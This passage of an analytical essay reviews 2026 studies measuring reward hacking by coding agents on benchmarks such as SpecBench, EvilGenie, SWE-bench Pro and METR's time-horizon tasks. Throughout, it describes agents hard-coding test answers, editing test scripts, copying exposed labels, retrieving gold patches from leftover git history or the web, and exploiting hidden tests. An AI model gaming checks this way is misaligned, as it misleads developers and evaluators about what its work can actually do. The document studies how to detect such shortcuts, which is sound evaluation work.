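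Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that might have distinguished between the two explanations. They added tests of feature combinations to the visible suite, in the fullest version about as hard as the held-out ones, and left the held-out suite unchanged. If agents had the skill and lacked only the incentive, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that the combinations were difficult to implement. Agents could also have hard-coded the extra tests, so the unchanged gaps don't rule out shortcuts. But the researchers' own explanation, difficulty, is hard to reconcile with their calling the same gap a measure of hacking.

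### A similar gap with few exploits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, measured both the gap and the number of shortcuts. The team ran 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 long engineering tasks, eight times each. The tasks range from speeding up database software to designing an electric aircraft. On 21 of them, the team could use the same formula to score the final work on the cases the agent had and on hidden cases. Scores were on average 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and 20 points lower for the software tasks. One in seven software attempts passed every check available during development but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

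Language models then read all 2,912 attempts for signs that the agent had pursued the score without doing the engineering, and people checked each finding. They counted 38 such attempts, or 1.3%. Even if all 38 were on the 21 scored tasks and each had a gap of 100 points, they would account for less than 2 of the 18 points.

The content of the hidden cases mattered much more. The gap averaged 10.6 points where Cole and colleagues drew the provided and hidden cases in the same way, and 23.8 points where the hidden cases differed by design. On one task the agent had to detect faults in machines it had no data from, and every submission scored perfectly on the provided data, so the visible score couldn't rank them. SpecBench's hidden tests also differ from the visible ones by design, so some of its gap would presumably appear however the agents behaved.

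The agents in OWE-Bench also seem to have misjudged their own work. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast their hidden scores from the logs of their runs, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. A model that knew it had only fitted the visible cases should have predicted a large drop. (It could also have been overstating its results, so this is suggestive at best.)

Some failures fall between a shortcut and a mistake. On a task to make a small version of the Python interpreter faster, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter, and measured its progress only on those programs. Gaps and shortcuts may also go together in some models. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the largest gap, 35 points, and the highest rate of exploit attempts, 5.3%. But it is only one of fourteen models, and the reviewers found no exploit in most of its attempts.

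### The best case for the broader label

Zhao and colleagues can reply that their definition of reward hacking doesn't depend on intent. They follow a formal account in which reward hacking means that optimizing a stand-in measure, here the visible score, pulls it away from the true objective. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can follow every rule, using only ordinary search or caching, and still make a score invalid as a measure of skill. A developer who sees a clean test report and ships the program is affected the same way whether the agent cheated or failed to notice the problem.

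It also seems wrong to judge the agent alone when a search program chooses among its attempts. The search program AIDE discarded a compiler that passed 43% of the held-out tests in favor of one that passed none. No step required a decision to deceive the user, but the system as a whole gave up real performance for a higher visible score, which is what "reward hacking" means in training.

*Building to the Test* (2026) reports that visible tests can also change what an agent sets out to build. Agents had to deliver a reusable software library, but the tests checked only a demonstration built on top of it. Some agents didn't use the tests, and they planned for reusable parts. One that did use them committed to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In one run, all 29 tests still passed with the library disabled, because the agent had written a second copy of the logic inside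 the demonstration. Failures like this come partly from the agent's plan, not just from the difficulty of the task, and some of SpecBench's isolated feature handlers may have a similar origin.

These are good reasons to measure the gap between visible and held-out scores and to worry about it. They best support calling the gap hacking when there is evidence that the agent gave up held-out performance for a higher visible score, such as a held-out score that falls as the visible one rises, or a plan to build only what the visible tests check. A positive gap in one finished program provides neither kind of evidence. Even the framework in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* counts a result as hacking only if the agent used some exposed information or control to raise its score.

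An earlier version of the SpecBench study, included as an appendix by Zhao and colleagues, shows how a run can be mislabeled as hacking. Agents sped up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. Zhao and colleagues count a run as hacking if the visible score improved and the private score did not, which was true of 73.8% of the kernel runs. Some agents cut corners, for instance by tuning a kernel to a narrow set of input shapes. But a kernel that accounts for little of the total running time can become much faster without measurably speeding up training, and the rule would count that legitimate improvement as a hack.

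A gap of zero isn't conclusive either. Some agents on the C compiler task had gaps of zero because their compilers didn't work at all, though Zhao and colleagues write that a gap of zero indicates no hacking.

### EvilGenie: checking held-out tests against other detectors

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared how well held-out tests and other methods detect shortcuts. The researchers took 154 hard programming-contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and put each in a folder with the problem statement, an empty solution file, a file of test cases with their expected answers, and the script that runs the tests. The agent could read and edit all of these files. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

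Three detectors then examined each submission by Codex (with GPT-5), Claude Code (Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). One flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Another flagged changes to the test files. The third was a language model that read the problem and the solution. People reviewed the flagged cases and identified hard-coded answers, tampering and what they called heuristic solutions, which follow some method but don't solve the general problem. One heuristic solution used brute force for small inputs and returned 0 for every large one.

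Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed the held-out ones. Human review found 7 cases of reward hacking, 3 heuristics and 4 honest programs, three of which were too slow and one of which missed an unusual case. Five of the seven hacks were on nine faulty problems, whose tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. In one of these problems, any pair of numbers with a certain property should be correct, but the test for the first sample input accepts only (20250126, 1), which an agent could hardly match except by copying it. On the 145 sound problems, the held-out tests flagged nine submissions, of which four were honest, three were heuristics and two were hacks.

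The held-out tests also missed shortcuts. On three sound problems, Claude Code submitted a heuristic that passed every visible and held-out test. The original test cases were badly distributed, and the held-out tests had the same gaps because they were a random sample of those cases. In another case, Gemini altered the test script, including its time limit, and then submitted a correct solution, so held-out tests could not have caught the tampering.

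Other shortcuts already failed the visible tests. Claude Code tried to hard-code answers on three sound problems but covered only a few of the cases, and at least two of the three attempts failed the visible tests. Most of its heuristic solutions failed them too. Human reviewers identified 33 of Claude Code's solutions to the sound problems as hard-coded or heuristic. Of these, 26 failed the visible tests, 3 passed everything, and only 4 passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones, which is the pattern the held-out method looks for. The 26 that failed the visible tests earned no reward, but they are most of the evidence about what the agent tends to do when it is stuck.

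The model judge did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no case that Gabor and colleagues knew of. They concluded that held-out tests had added very little and left them out when they tested more models. The comparison is small, with only 12 confirmed positives for the judges to find, and people read only a sample of the submissions that no detector had flagged. Contest solutions are also short, which makes them easier to judge than a 30,000-line database. The file-edit detector was less reliable for Gemini, which often deleted the test files after solving a problem correctly, apparently to tidy up.

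Gabor and colleagues do see a use for held-out tests as a first filter that takes few resources, because the tests caught every hard-coded solution to a sound problem. That finding and SpecBench's results suggest a trade-off in how researchers choose the hidden tests. If the hidden tests are a random sample from the same set as the visible ones, a failure is fairly good evidence of memorization or a narrow fit, but weaknesses common to the whole set go undetected. Tests of a new kind will expose more bad programs, but failing them is weaker evidence of how a program came to be bad.

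### Agents under pressure to raise a public score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, reverses the procedure by looking for shortcuts in the code itself and recording hidden scores alongside. Its agents trained prediction models. Each workspace held training data and a public evaluation file that included the correct answers, known as labels. A second, private evaluation set was hidden from the agents. After every round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

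In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts to predict a yes-or-no label from census data. In all ten attempts, the agent used the public labels improperly within ten rounds. Public accuracy reached 100% every time, while private accuracy averaged about 81%.

The main study ran 13 agents three times each on 34 tasks adapted from competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found exploitation in 403 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, with no explanation for the difference.) Exploitation occurred on every task and in every agent except Llama 3.3 70B. The agents usually copied the labels into their predictions or trained on them. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of the 214 rounds checked, and most of its errors were missed exploits, so the true count may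 be somewhat higher.

The size of the gap between public and private scores is a poor guide to whether an agent copied the public labels. Two of the runs involved such copying, but their gaps were very different. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to rewrite Russian text as it would be spoken, had a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.97. Claude Opus 4.6, which had to locate and identify characters in old Japanese documents, had a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. The private scores differed because the Russian task had an easy ordinary solution that reached 0.97 without any copying, while the Japanese program had no other method to use when the labels were missing. The table compares these two runs with three SpecBench programs.

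| Program | Visible score | Held-out score | Gap in points | Where the visible score came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Japanese characters | 100% | 0% | 100 | Copied labels |
| Codex, C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 | Stored answers to the visible tests |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Real code, each feature built separately |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Real code, not developed on these tests |
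| Sonnet 4.6, Russian text | 100% | 97% | 3 | Copied labels |

Both honest programs have larger gaps than one of the three shortcuts, so no threshold on the gap would separate the shortcuts from the honest work. The scores come from different tasks and measures, so ranking the programs by gap has no meaning beyond that.

Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models exploited more. Across the 13 agents, the rank correlation between private performance and the rate of exploitation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all thirty. In SpecBench, the weaker models had the larger gaps. The two results can both be true, since weaker models may write worse systems while stronger ones are quicker to notice and use an exposed answer. Together, they don't support a single claim about whether more capable models hack more or less. Which models hack more may also depend on the opportunity.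 In EvilGenie, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less. Researchers can also create the opportunity themselves, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) does by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks.

How much we can infer about the agents' dispositions from the results depends on the instructions. The default prompt said that the public file included labels and told the agent to focus on improving the benchmark score "while respecting the task contract". It did not forbid using the labels. Most machine-learning engineers would know not to copy them, but an agent could have taken the request literally.

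Chen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt and of the user's messages. They ran four agents once on each of three tasks, so every figure rests on 12 runs. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels. When the prompt called the file a held-out test and asked the agent to treat it as one, 9 still exploited them. When it explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning or prediction, 1 did. By round five, 3 runs had exploited the labels when the user was mildly encouraging, 9 when the user sent the insistent messages of the main study, and 5 when the user was outright abusive.

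The milder reminder failed on the Japanese task. Opus 4.6 reread it, decided that it should not train on the labels, and then copied them into its submission. Its private score rose from 0.00 to 0.01.

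## Running the tasks again with the answers sealed off

Added or hidden tests can't catch an agent that looks up the true fix, because a copy of the gold patch passes any fair test. This differs from copying labels, which doesn't help an agent on private cases.

An agent can often find the original fix, because developers published it on the web when they repaired the bug. The fix may also be in the agent's own working copy, because benchmark builders usually clone a project's whole history and then reset it to the moment before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a reset moves a pointer without deleting anything, so the later changes can stay in the repository's storage. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes models on SWE-bench Verified that found the human patch this way and reproduced it verbatim.

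An agent can take this shortcut without intending to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a security bug in bluemonday, a library that strips dangerous code from web pages. The bug description mentioned an earlier issue, and the agent found the original fix when it searched the project's history for that issue. The paper argues that a developer would have done the same and that the fault lies with the benchmark for including the answer. *FrogNano* (2026) gives a model judge written rules for spotting reward hacking. Under those rules, reading changes made before the task's starting point is normal debugging, but reading the later fix is a leak. According to the rules, confusing the two is the most common source of false alarms.

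### How a sealed re-run differs from a re-score

Unlike re-scoring, which applies a different verifier to existing work, a sealed re-run has agents attempt the tasks again without access to the answers and grades them with the same verifier. The difference in scores therefore also includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two sets of attempts.

Setups for sealing off the answers differ in what they block. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access that keeps only the repository history from before the original issue. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, the agent gets a repository with a single commit and no earlier history. That setup blocks five GitHub addresses but leaves the rest of the web open. CAIS warns that stronger models may find ways around these fixes. *The State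 of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around the block.

Sealing also removes material that an honest agent would use. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that some issues link to a web page or a screenshot that explains the bug. Its team blocked web retrieval anyway because they judged the leak to be the greater problem. Where they could not switch off an agent's access to project history, they searched the logs afterwards and counted any successful run that had used the history commands as a failure. This re-scoring by behavior needs no new attempts, but it also fails an agent that read only old history and then wrote its own fix.

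Sealing off the answers can also break the scoring. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports two SWE-bench Pro tasks on which the gold patch failed in every condition tested, and the logs showed network errors each time. The missing network connection may be the cause, since gold patches reportedly pass on all 642 tasks in the benchmark's September 2026 revision, which leaves the network on during scoring. Researchers can avoid this problem by sealing only the agent's working session and restoring normal conditions before the tests run.

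Some results change between runs by chance, even when nothing is sealed. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 five times on all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. It passed 57.45% of tasks on an average attempt, and 63.10% if a pass on either of two attempts counted. The difference, 5.65% of tasks, is the share that would fail on a first attempt and pass on a second. By symmetry, an equal share would go the other way, so about 41 tasks, or one in ten of the passes, would change from pass to fail between two identical runs. Changes in the two directions largely cancel in the total, so two single runs should differ by more than about 2.4 points only one time in twenty. On a 300-task benchmark with the same instability, that threshold would be about 3.8 points. But because individual results still vary, comparing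 one open run with one sealed run can't show which passes depended on a leak.

### Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8

The best-known sealed re-run is Jain's study for Cursor, which MIRI dates to June 2026. It combined two measurements that usually appear separately. A model first reviewed the agent's attempts to judge how the agent had reached its answers, and the agent then repeated the benchmark with the answers sealed off.

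The auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8 Max, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. It saw the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. An auditor that knew the result might read an ambiguous attempt as honest if it failed and suspicious if it passed. Jain reports that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent retrieved the known fix rather than deriving it. In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged fix or the repaired file on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the repository's own history.

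Some agents had worked out that an answer existed. In a task from jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the machine's installed copy of jq. The machine image was made after the bug was fixed, so that copy worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

For the sealed run, Cursor replaced the repository's history with a single commit and restored the original only for scoring. It blocked network access except to a list of package registries, the sites from which programs download libraries. These restrictions lowered Opus 4.8 Max's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a percentage point.

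The seal changed how the models compared with each other, as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a companion benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary setup and by 6.0 under the seal, with both models at maximum effort. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of the 18 configurations in the ordinary setup and last under the seal. Opus 4.8 also lost more at higher effort, dropping between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower settings and 8.2 and 9.1 at the top two.

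Cursor has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Composer, and Jain uses them to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But the results are unflattering to Composer, which had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor says it doesn't treat that model's ordinary Pro score as reliable. The study is also limited by its use of out-of-date images. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from theirs, so a repeat with current images might find less retrieval from history. That change doesn't prevent retrieval from the public web, which made up most of the total.

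### Why 63% retrieved is not 63% lost

Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of tasks, and the auditor judged that 63% of those passes came from retrieval. Those retrieved passes would account for 54.9 points of its score, or about 401 tasks. Yet with the answers sealed off, its score fell by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks.

Suppose the seal affected nothing except retrieval, and let q be the share of the retrieved successes that the model would have solved unaided. Then

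fall = pass rate × retrieved share × (1 − q)

14.1 = 87.1 × 0.63 × (1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.74. On this assumption, about a quarter of the retrieved successes depended on retrieval. In the other three-quarters, the model copied a fix for a bug that it could have repaired by itself.

The 63% is the share of the agent's passes in which it took the shortcut, and the 14.1 points estimate how much the shortcut raised its score. Subtracting all the retrieved passes would put the model's unaided score at about 32%, less than half of what it scored with the answers sealed off. The 14-point fall alone could suggest that it retrieved answers on one task in seven, but it did so in most of its passes.

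The estimate of a quarter is rough and could be too high or too low. If losing documentation made some tasks harder for agents that were solving them honestly, copied fixes explain only part of the fall, and the true fraction is lower. If agents could still reach some fixes, the true fraction is higher. A package registry, for instance, might offer a later release of the project under repair with the fix included. The estimate also depends on the auditor, which is a fallible model. If the correct share of passes that were retrieved were 50% rather than 63%, about a third of the retrieved passes would have depended on retrieval. Chance matters less, because the 14.1-point fall is several times the difference expected between two identical runs.

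Faulty tests complicate what it means for a score to have depended on access to the answers. If a task's tests reject some correct fixes, an agent that copies the gold patch passes, while one that writes a different correct fix may fail. Sealing off the answers then lowers the score even though the agent can do the work.

Opus 4.8 lost only a quarter of its retrieved passes when the answers were sealed off, which suggests that it tends to check whether a fix exists before writing one. If it searched only after getting stuck, it would mostly retrieve answers to tasks it couldn't solve, and sealing them off would make it lose nearly all of its retrieved passes. Jain published no retrieval share for Composer 2.5, so the same calculation isn't possible. Its score fell by 20.7 points, so if only retrieval changed, at least 28% of its passes depended on a leak.

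*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of three open-weight models, reports that telling agents to construct original solutions sharply reduced the shortcuts and barely affected how well the agents solved problems. An instruction has the advantage of leaving documentation and older history available to an honest agent, but it only works if the agent obeys. The paper concludes that prompts can't replace isolation.

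### Sealing only the history

Jain changed history and network access together, so his results can't separate their effects. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services isolated the effect of history. They kept the internet off throughout and ran SWE-bench Pro both in the public containers as released and in copies with all later history removed. Both versions had the same starting files and earlier history, so the removal took nothing away from an honest agent.

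They tested 17 models. The table shows the seven whose scores fell by more than one point. The other ten scores moved by less than a point, and three of those were slightly higher with the answers sealed off.

| Model | As released | Later history removed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
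| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.4% | 49.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.7% | 45.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 |

The scores have a margin of error of about ±1.6 points, so only the four largest drops are clearly more than noise. The paper's introduction gives the inflation as up to 6.9%, but that figure excludes Qwen3-Coder Next, whose score dropped by twice as much.

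The leak also affects one of the paper's other claims. Gupta and colleagues present their agent software as matching or beating the scores that model developers publish, and on SWE-bench Pro they count five models as beating them. All five results come from the containers as released. With later history removed, three of the five score below the published figure. Qwen3-Coder Next goes from 13 points above its developer's 44.3% to a point below it. (The developers may have used leaky containers as well, so the published figures aren't a clean standard either.)

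For the closed models, Gupta and colleagues also counted the passing runs in which the agent had displayed the exact commit containing the gold patch. For GPT-5.4, these runs made up 5.3% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 3.3 points in the rerun, so it could pass some of those tasks without the leak. For Opus 4.6, they made up 4.7% of all tasks, but its score fell by 6.9 points. The extra loss presumably comes from leaks that the count misses, such as a later commit that contains the same change.

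The two studies got very different results for Opus 4.6. It lost under a point in Cursor's study, where the seal closed both routes, and almost seven points in Gupta and colleagues' study, where the seal closed only one. Noise of two or three points doesn't explain that difference. The most likely cause is the surrounding software and the prompts. Jain says that both the size of the gaps and the number of hacking attempts depended on the prompts Cursor used. This weakens his conclusion that newer models hack far more than older ones, since that conclusion rests partly on the near-zero result for Opus 4.6. Newer models may still hack more. In Gupta and colleagues' results, Anthropic's four earlier models all lost less than a point, and GPT-5.4 lost more than its predecessors. But the rise starts a generation earlier than Cursor's data suggest, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows no loss.

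An experiment with four Qwen models shows that the prompt can greatly affect how much an agent gains from leaked answers. Gupta and colleagues told the agents to consult the project's history before editing any file, which is ordinary advice for a developer. Qwen3.5 27B had gained nothing from the leak by default, but with this advice its score rose from 47.4% to 55.5%. Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. The experiment didn't test the same advice in a sealed repository, so some of the improvement may come from reading older history rather than the leaked answers.

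*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a smaller check on a different benchmark. Its developers found that the program that built their containers had removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. They ran eight models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual before and after fixing this, and none scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each result comes from a single run, so Qwen's drop could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why none of the eight models improved.

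### Searching when there is nothing to find

A score from a sealed run doesn't show whether the agent tried to find the answer. Gui studied this with 20 tasks from a private collection based on three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. He chose tasks that models solve only some of the time. The agents could read the code but not change it, and had to propose a solution. He blocked the network and deleted all of the code's later history, including leftovers in storage. Eight models from Chinese developers attempted each task three times, and Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

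Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity: looking for later changes online or through ordinary version-control commands, digging through the repository's internal storage for deleted changes, and searching the machine outside the repository. The models usually tried to solve the task first and searched when they got stuck. No model searched on two of the tasks, which were both simple; one involved a malformed email address in a copyright notice. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, and Kimi K2.7 Code searched on one.

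In one attempt at a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often clone a repository at an early commit and that the fix might still be stored in it. It searched the repository's storage, tried the network, and looked for a second copy of the source code on the machine. When these failed, it made its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug and tried to download their version. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

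None of these searches can have raised a score by finding the fix, because the fix wasn't there. Gui didn't compare scores with and without a leak, so this follows from how he built the environment and is not a measured result. His models searched often and gained nothing, whereas in the Cursor case Opus 4.8 Max retrieved answers in most of its passes, and a minority of its passes depended on doing so. A benchmark that reported only sealed scores wouldn't reveal either behavior.

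The count of searches probably includes some honest work. Looking through installed packages can be ordinary engineering, as Gui says of one build failure where every model did it. Some of his other categories, such as listing the system's libraries, may also include ordinary work. For historical bugs, no change to the environment can remove what a model remembers from training. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered something about the upstream code even though the network was closed.

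Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers. That would explain why they keep searching when there is nothing to gain. But he observed only the finished models, and a generally resourceful agent that had run out of ideas might search the same places.

In Gui's baseline, Opus 4.8 did not search on any task except the build failure, and he infers that Anthropic has resolved the problem in its recent models. But Cursor's auditor found that the same model retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes. Cursor ran it at maximum effort on well-known public bugs, with web access and permission to edit. Gui gave it a read-only repository and no network access, so his result is weak evidence of how it behaves under Cursor's conditions.

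## Human reviewers and model judges as second graders

A test suite only runs the final code. A reviewer who reads the patch can also notice a value hard-coded to match an example, or a change that hides an error instead of fixing it, even if no test reaches that line. A reviewer who reads the whole rollout can see where the fix came from, which is how Cursor's auditor caught Opus 4.8 copying published fixes. They can also see shortcuts the agent tried that didn't raise its score.

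Human reviewers and model judges are less consistent than tests. Two competent engineers may disagree about the same patch, and either may judge it differently after learning who wrote it or whether it passed the tests. A re-grade by reviewers or model judges therefore needs an estimate of how often they are wrong.

### Maintainers reviewing patches that had passed

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers (developers who decide which changes a project accepts) re-graded coding agents' work. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

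The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, which METR took from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, a random half of the human fixes for the same tasks. METR didn't tell them who or what had written any patch. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They also gave a main reason for any refusal and rated how far the patch had got toward something they would merge, from 0 to 100%.

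Some of the conditions favored the agents. METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require. The maintainers didn't know who had written the patches, but they couldn't run the projects' automated checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed the original grader, which was built from tests.

### Adjusting for noise with the gold patches

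The gold patches served as a check on the reviewers, because a maintainer had already merged each one into the real project. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which maintainers differ.

METR reports every score as a percentage of this baseline. If the reviewers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores don't change, because gold patches pass the tests by construction. On this scale, maintainer scores averaged 24.2 points below test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2).

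Those two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. Let A be the average test pass rate and M the average share of tasks on which the reviewers would merge the patch, both in percent:

A − M = 34.9

A − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting one from the other gives M ≈ 23 and A ≈ 58, so the reviewers accepted about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing 39 by 68 gives 58%, so about 42% of the passing agent patches fell below the standard of the human fixes, which METR describes as roughly half.

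The division rests on an assumption about the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose they accept a share s of the patches that deserve merging and a share f of those that don't. If they accept a share q overall, the share that deserves merging is

(q − f)/(s − f)

METR's adjustment takes s from the gold patches and in effect sets f to zero, as if maintainers never accepted a bad patch. The study did not measure f. If the reviewers accepted one bad patch in ten, about 51% of the passing agent patches would deserve acceptance, not 58%. The adjustment could also err in the other direction. METR acknowledges that reviewers may have recognized some gold patches, which would make the 68% baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

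The baseline also comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and across that range the adjusted gap runs from about 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 excludes this uncertainty, as METR says, so the 24.2-point estimate is less precise than it looks. I still expect a gap, because none of these values brings it near zero.

METR also used a second criterion, counting a patch as a success if the reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches met it. The unadjusted gap on this criterion was 23.8 points, and the adjusted scores were close to those in the main analysis, which gives some reassurance about the main result.

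Each patch had a single reviewer. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided their patches between them, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers of the same project would agree. The 68% reflects both the reviewers' personal taste and any change in a project's standards since the original merge.

METR also assumed that the reviewers would refuse every patch that had failed the tests. It checked this assumption using the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. Valid work had failed the tests on one of the 27 issues, and correcting for that rate hardly changed the results.

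### Reasons for rejection

The reviewers could reject a patch for core functionality failures (it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs), for breaking other code, or for poor code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than 3.5 Sonnet, but the reviewers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. The share of mergeable patches barely rose with Claude 4 Opus, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

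A patch rejected for code quality might, for example, be wordy or ignore the project's conventions. The code works, and a tidy version would have passed the same tests, so the poor style isn't a shortcut. It isn't an accepted error either, unless the task was to write something a maintainer would merge, which SWE-bench doesn't require. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of these problems.

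Rejections for core functionality or broken code are accepted errors if the reviewer was right. Some might also be shortcuts, but the maintainers saw only the patches, not a record of how the agents produced them. The maintainer gap combines wrong code with untidy code, so it isn't comparable with the 14.56-point drop in scores that SWE-ABS produced by adding tests.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, because each agent submitted only once, while human developers usually revise after comments. The study covers part of one benchmark and one agent program, and its newest model is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. Adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR treats this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5, and among models that were state of the art when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error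 of 12.1. On scikit-learn the trend was reversed.

### One model, 11 hours or 270

METR also uses readers to judge how an agent got its result when it measures time horizons, and a single scoring rule can affect the measurement more than everything else in the evaluation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

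METR runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacks, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. Under the standard rule, a run they judge to be cheating counts as a failure.

METR (2026) applied this procedure to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of agent program. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which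 it detected cheating.

| Runs judged as cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February. At 270 hours, Sol would have been far ahead of every model on METR's chart. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result.)

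### Why a few long tasks move the estimate so far

METR fits a curve to each model's results. The version that METR (2026) described in March gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are then (h/t)^β, so each time the task length grows by a given factor, the odds shrink by a fixed factor.

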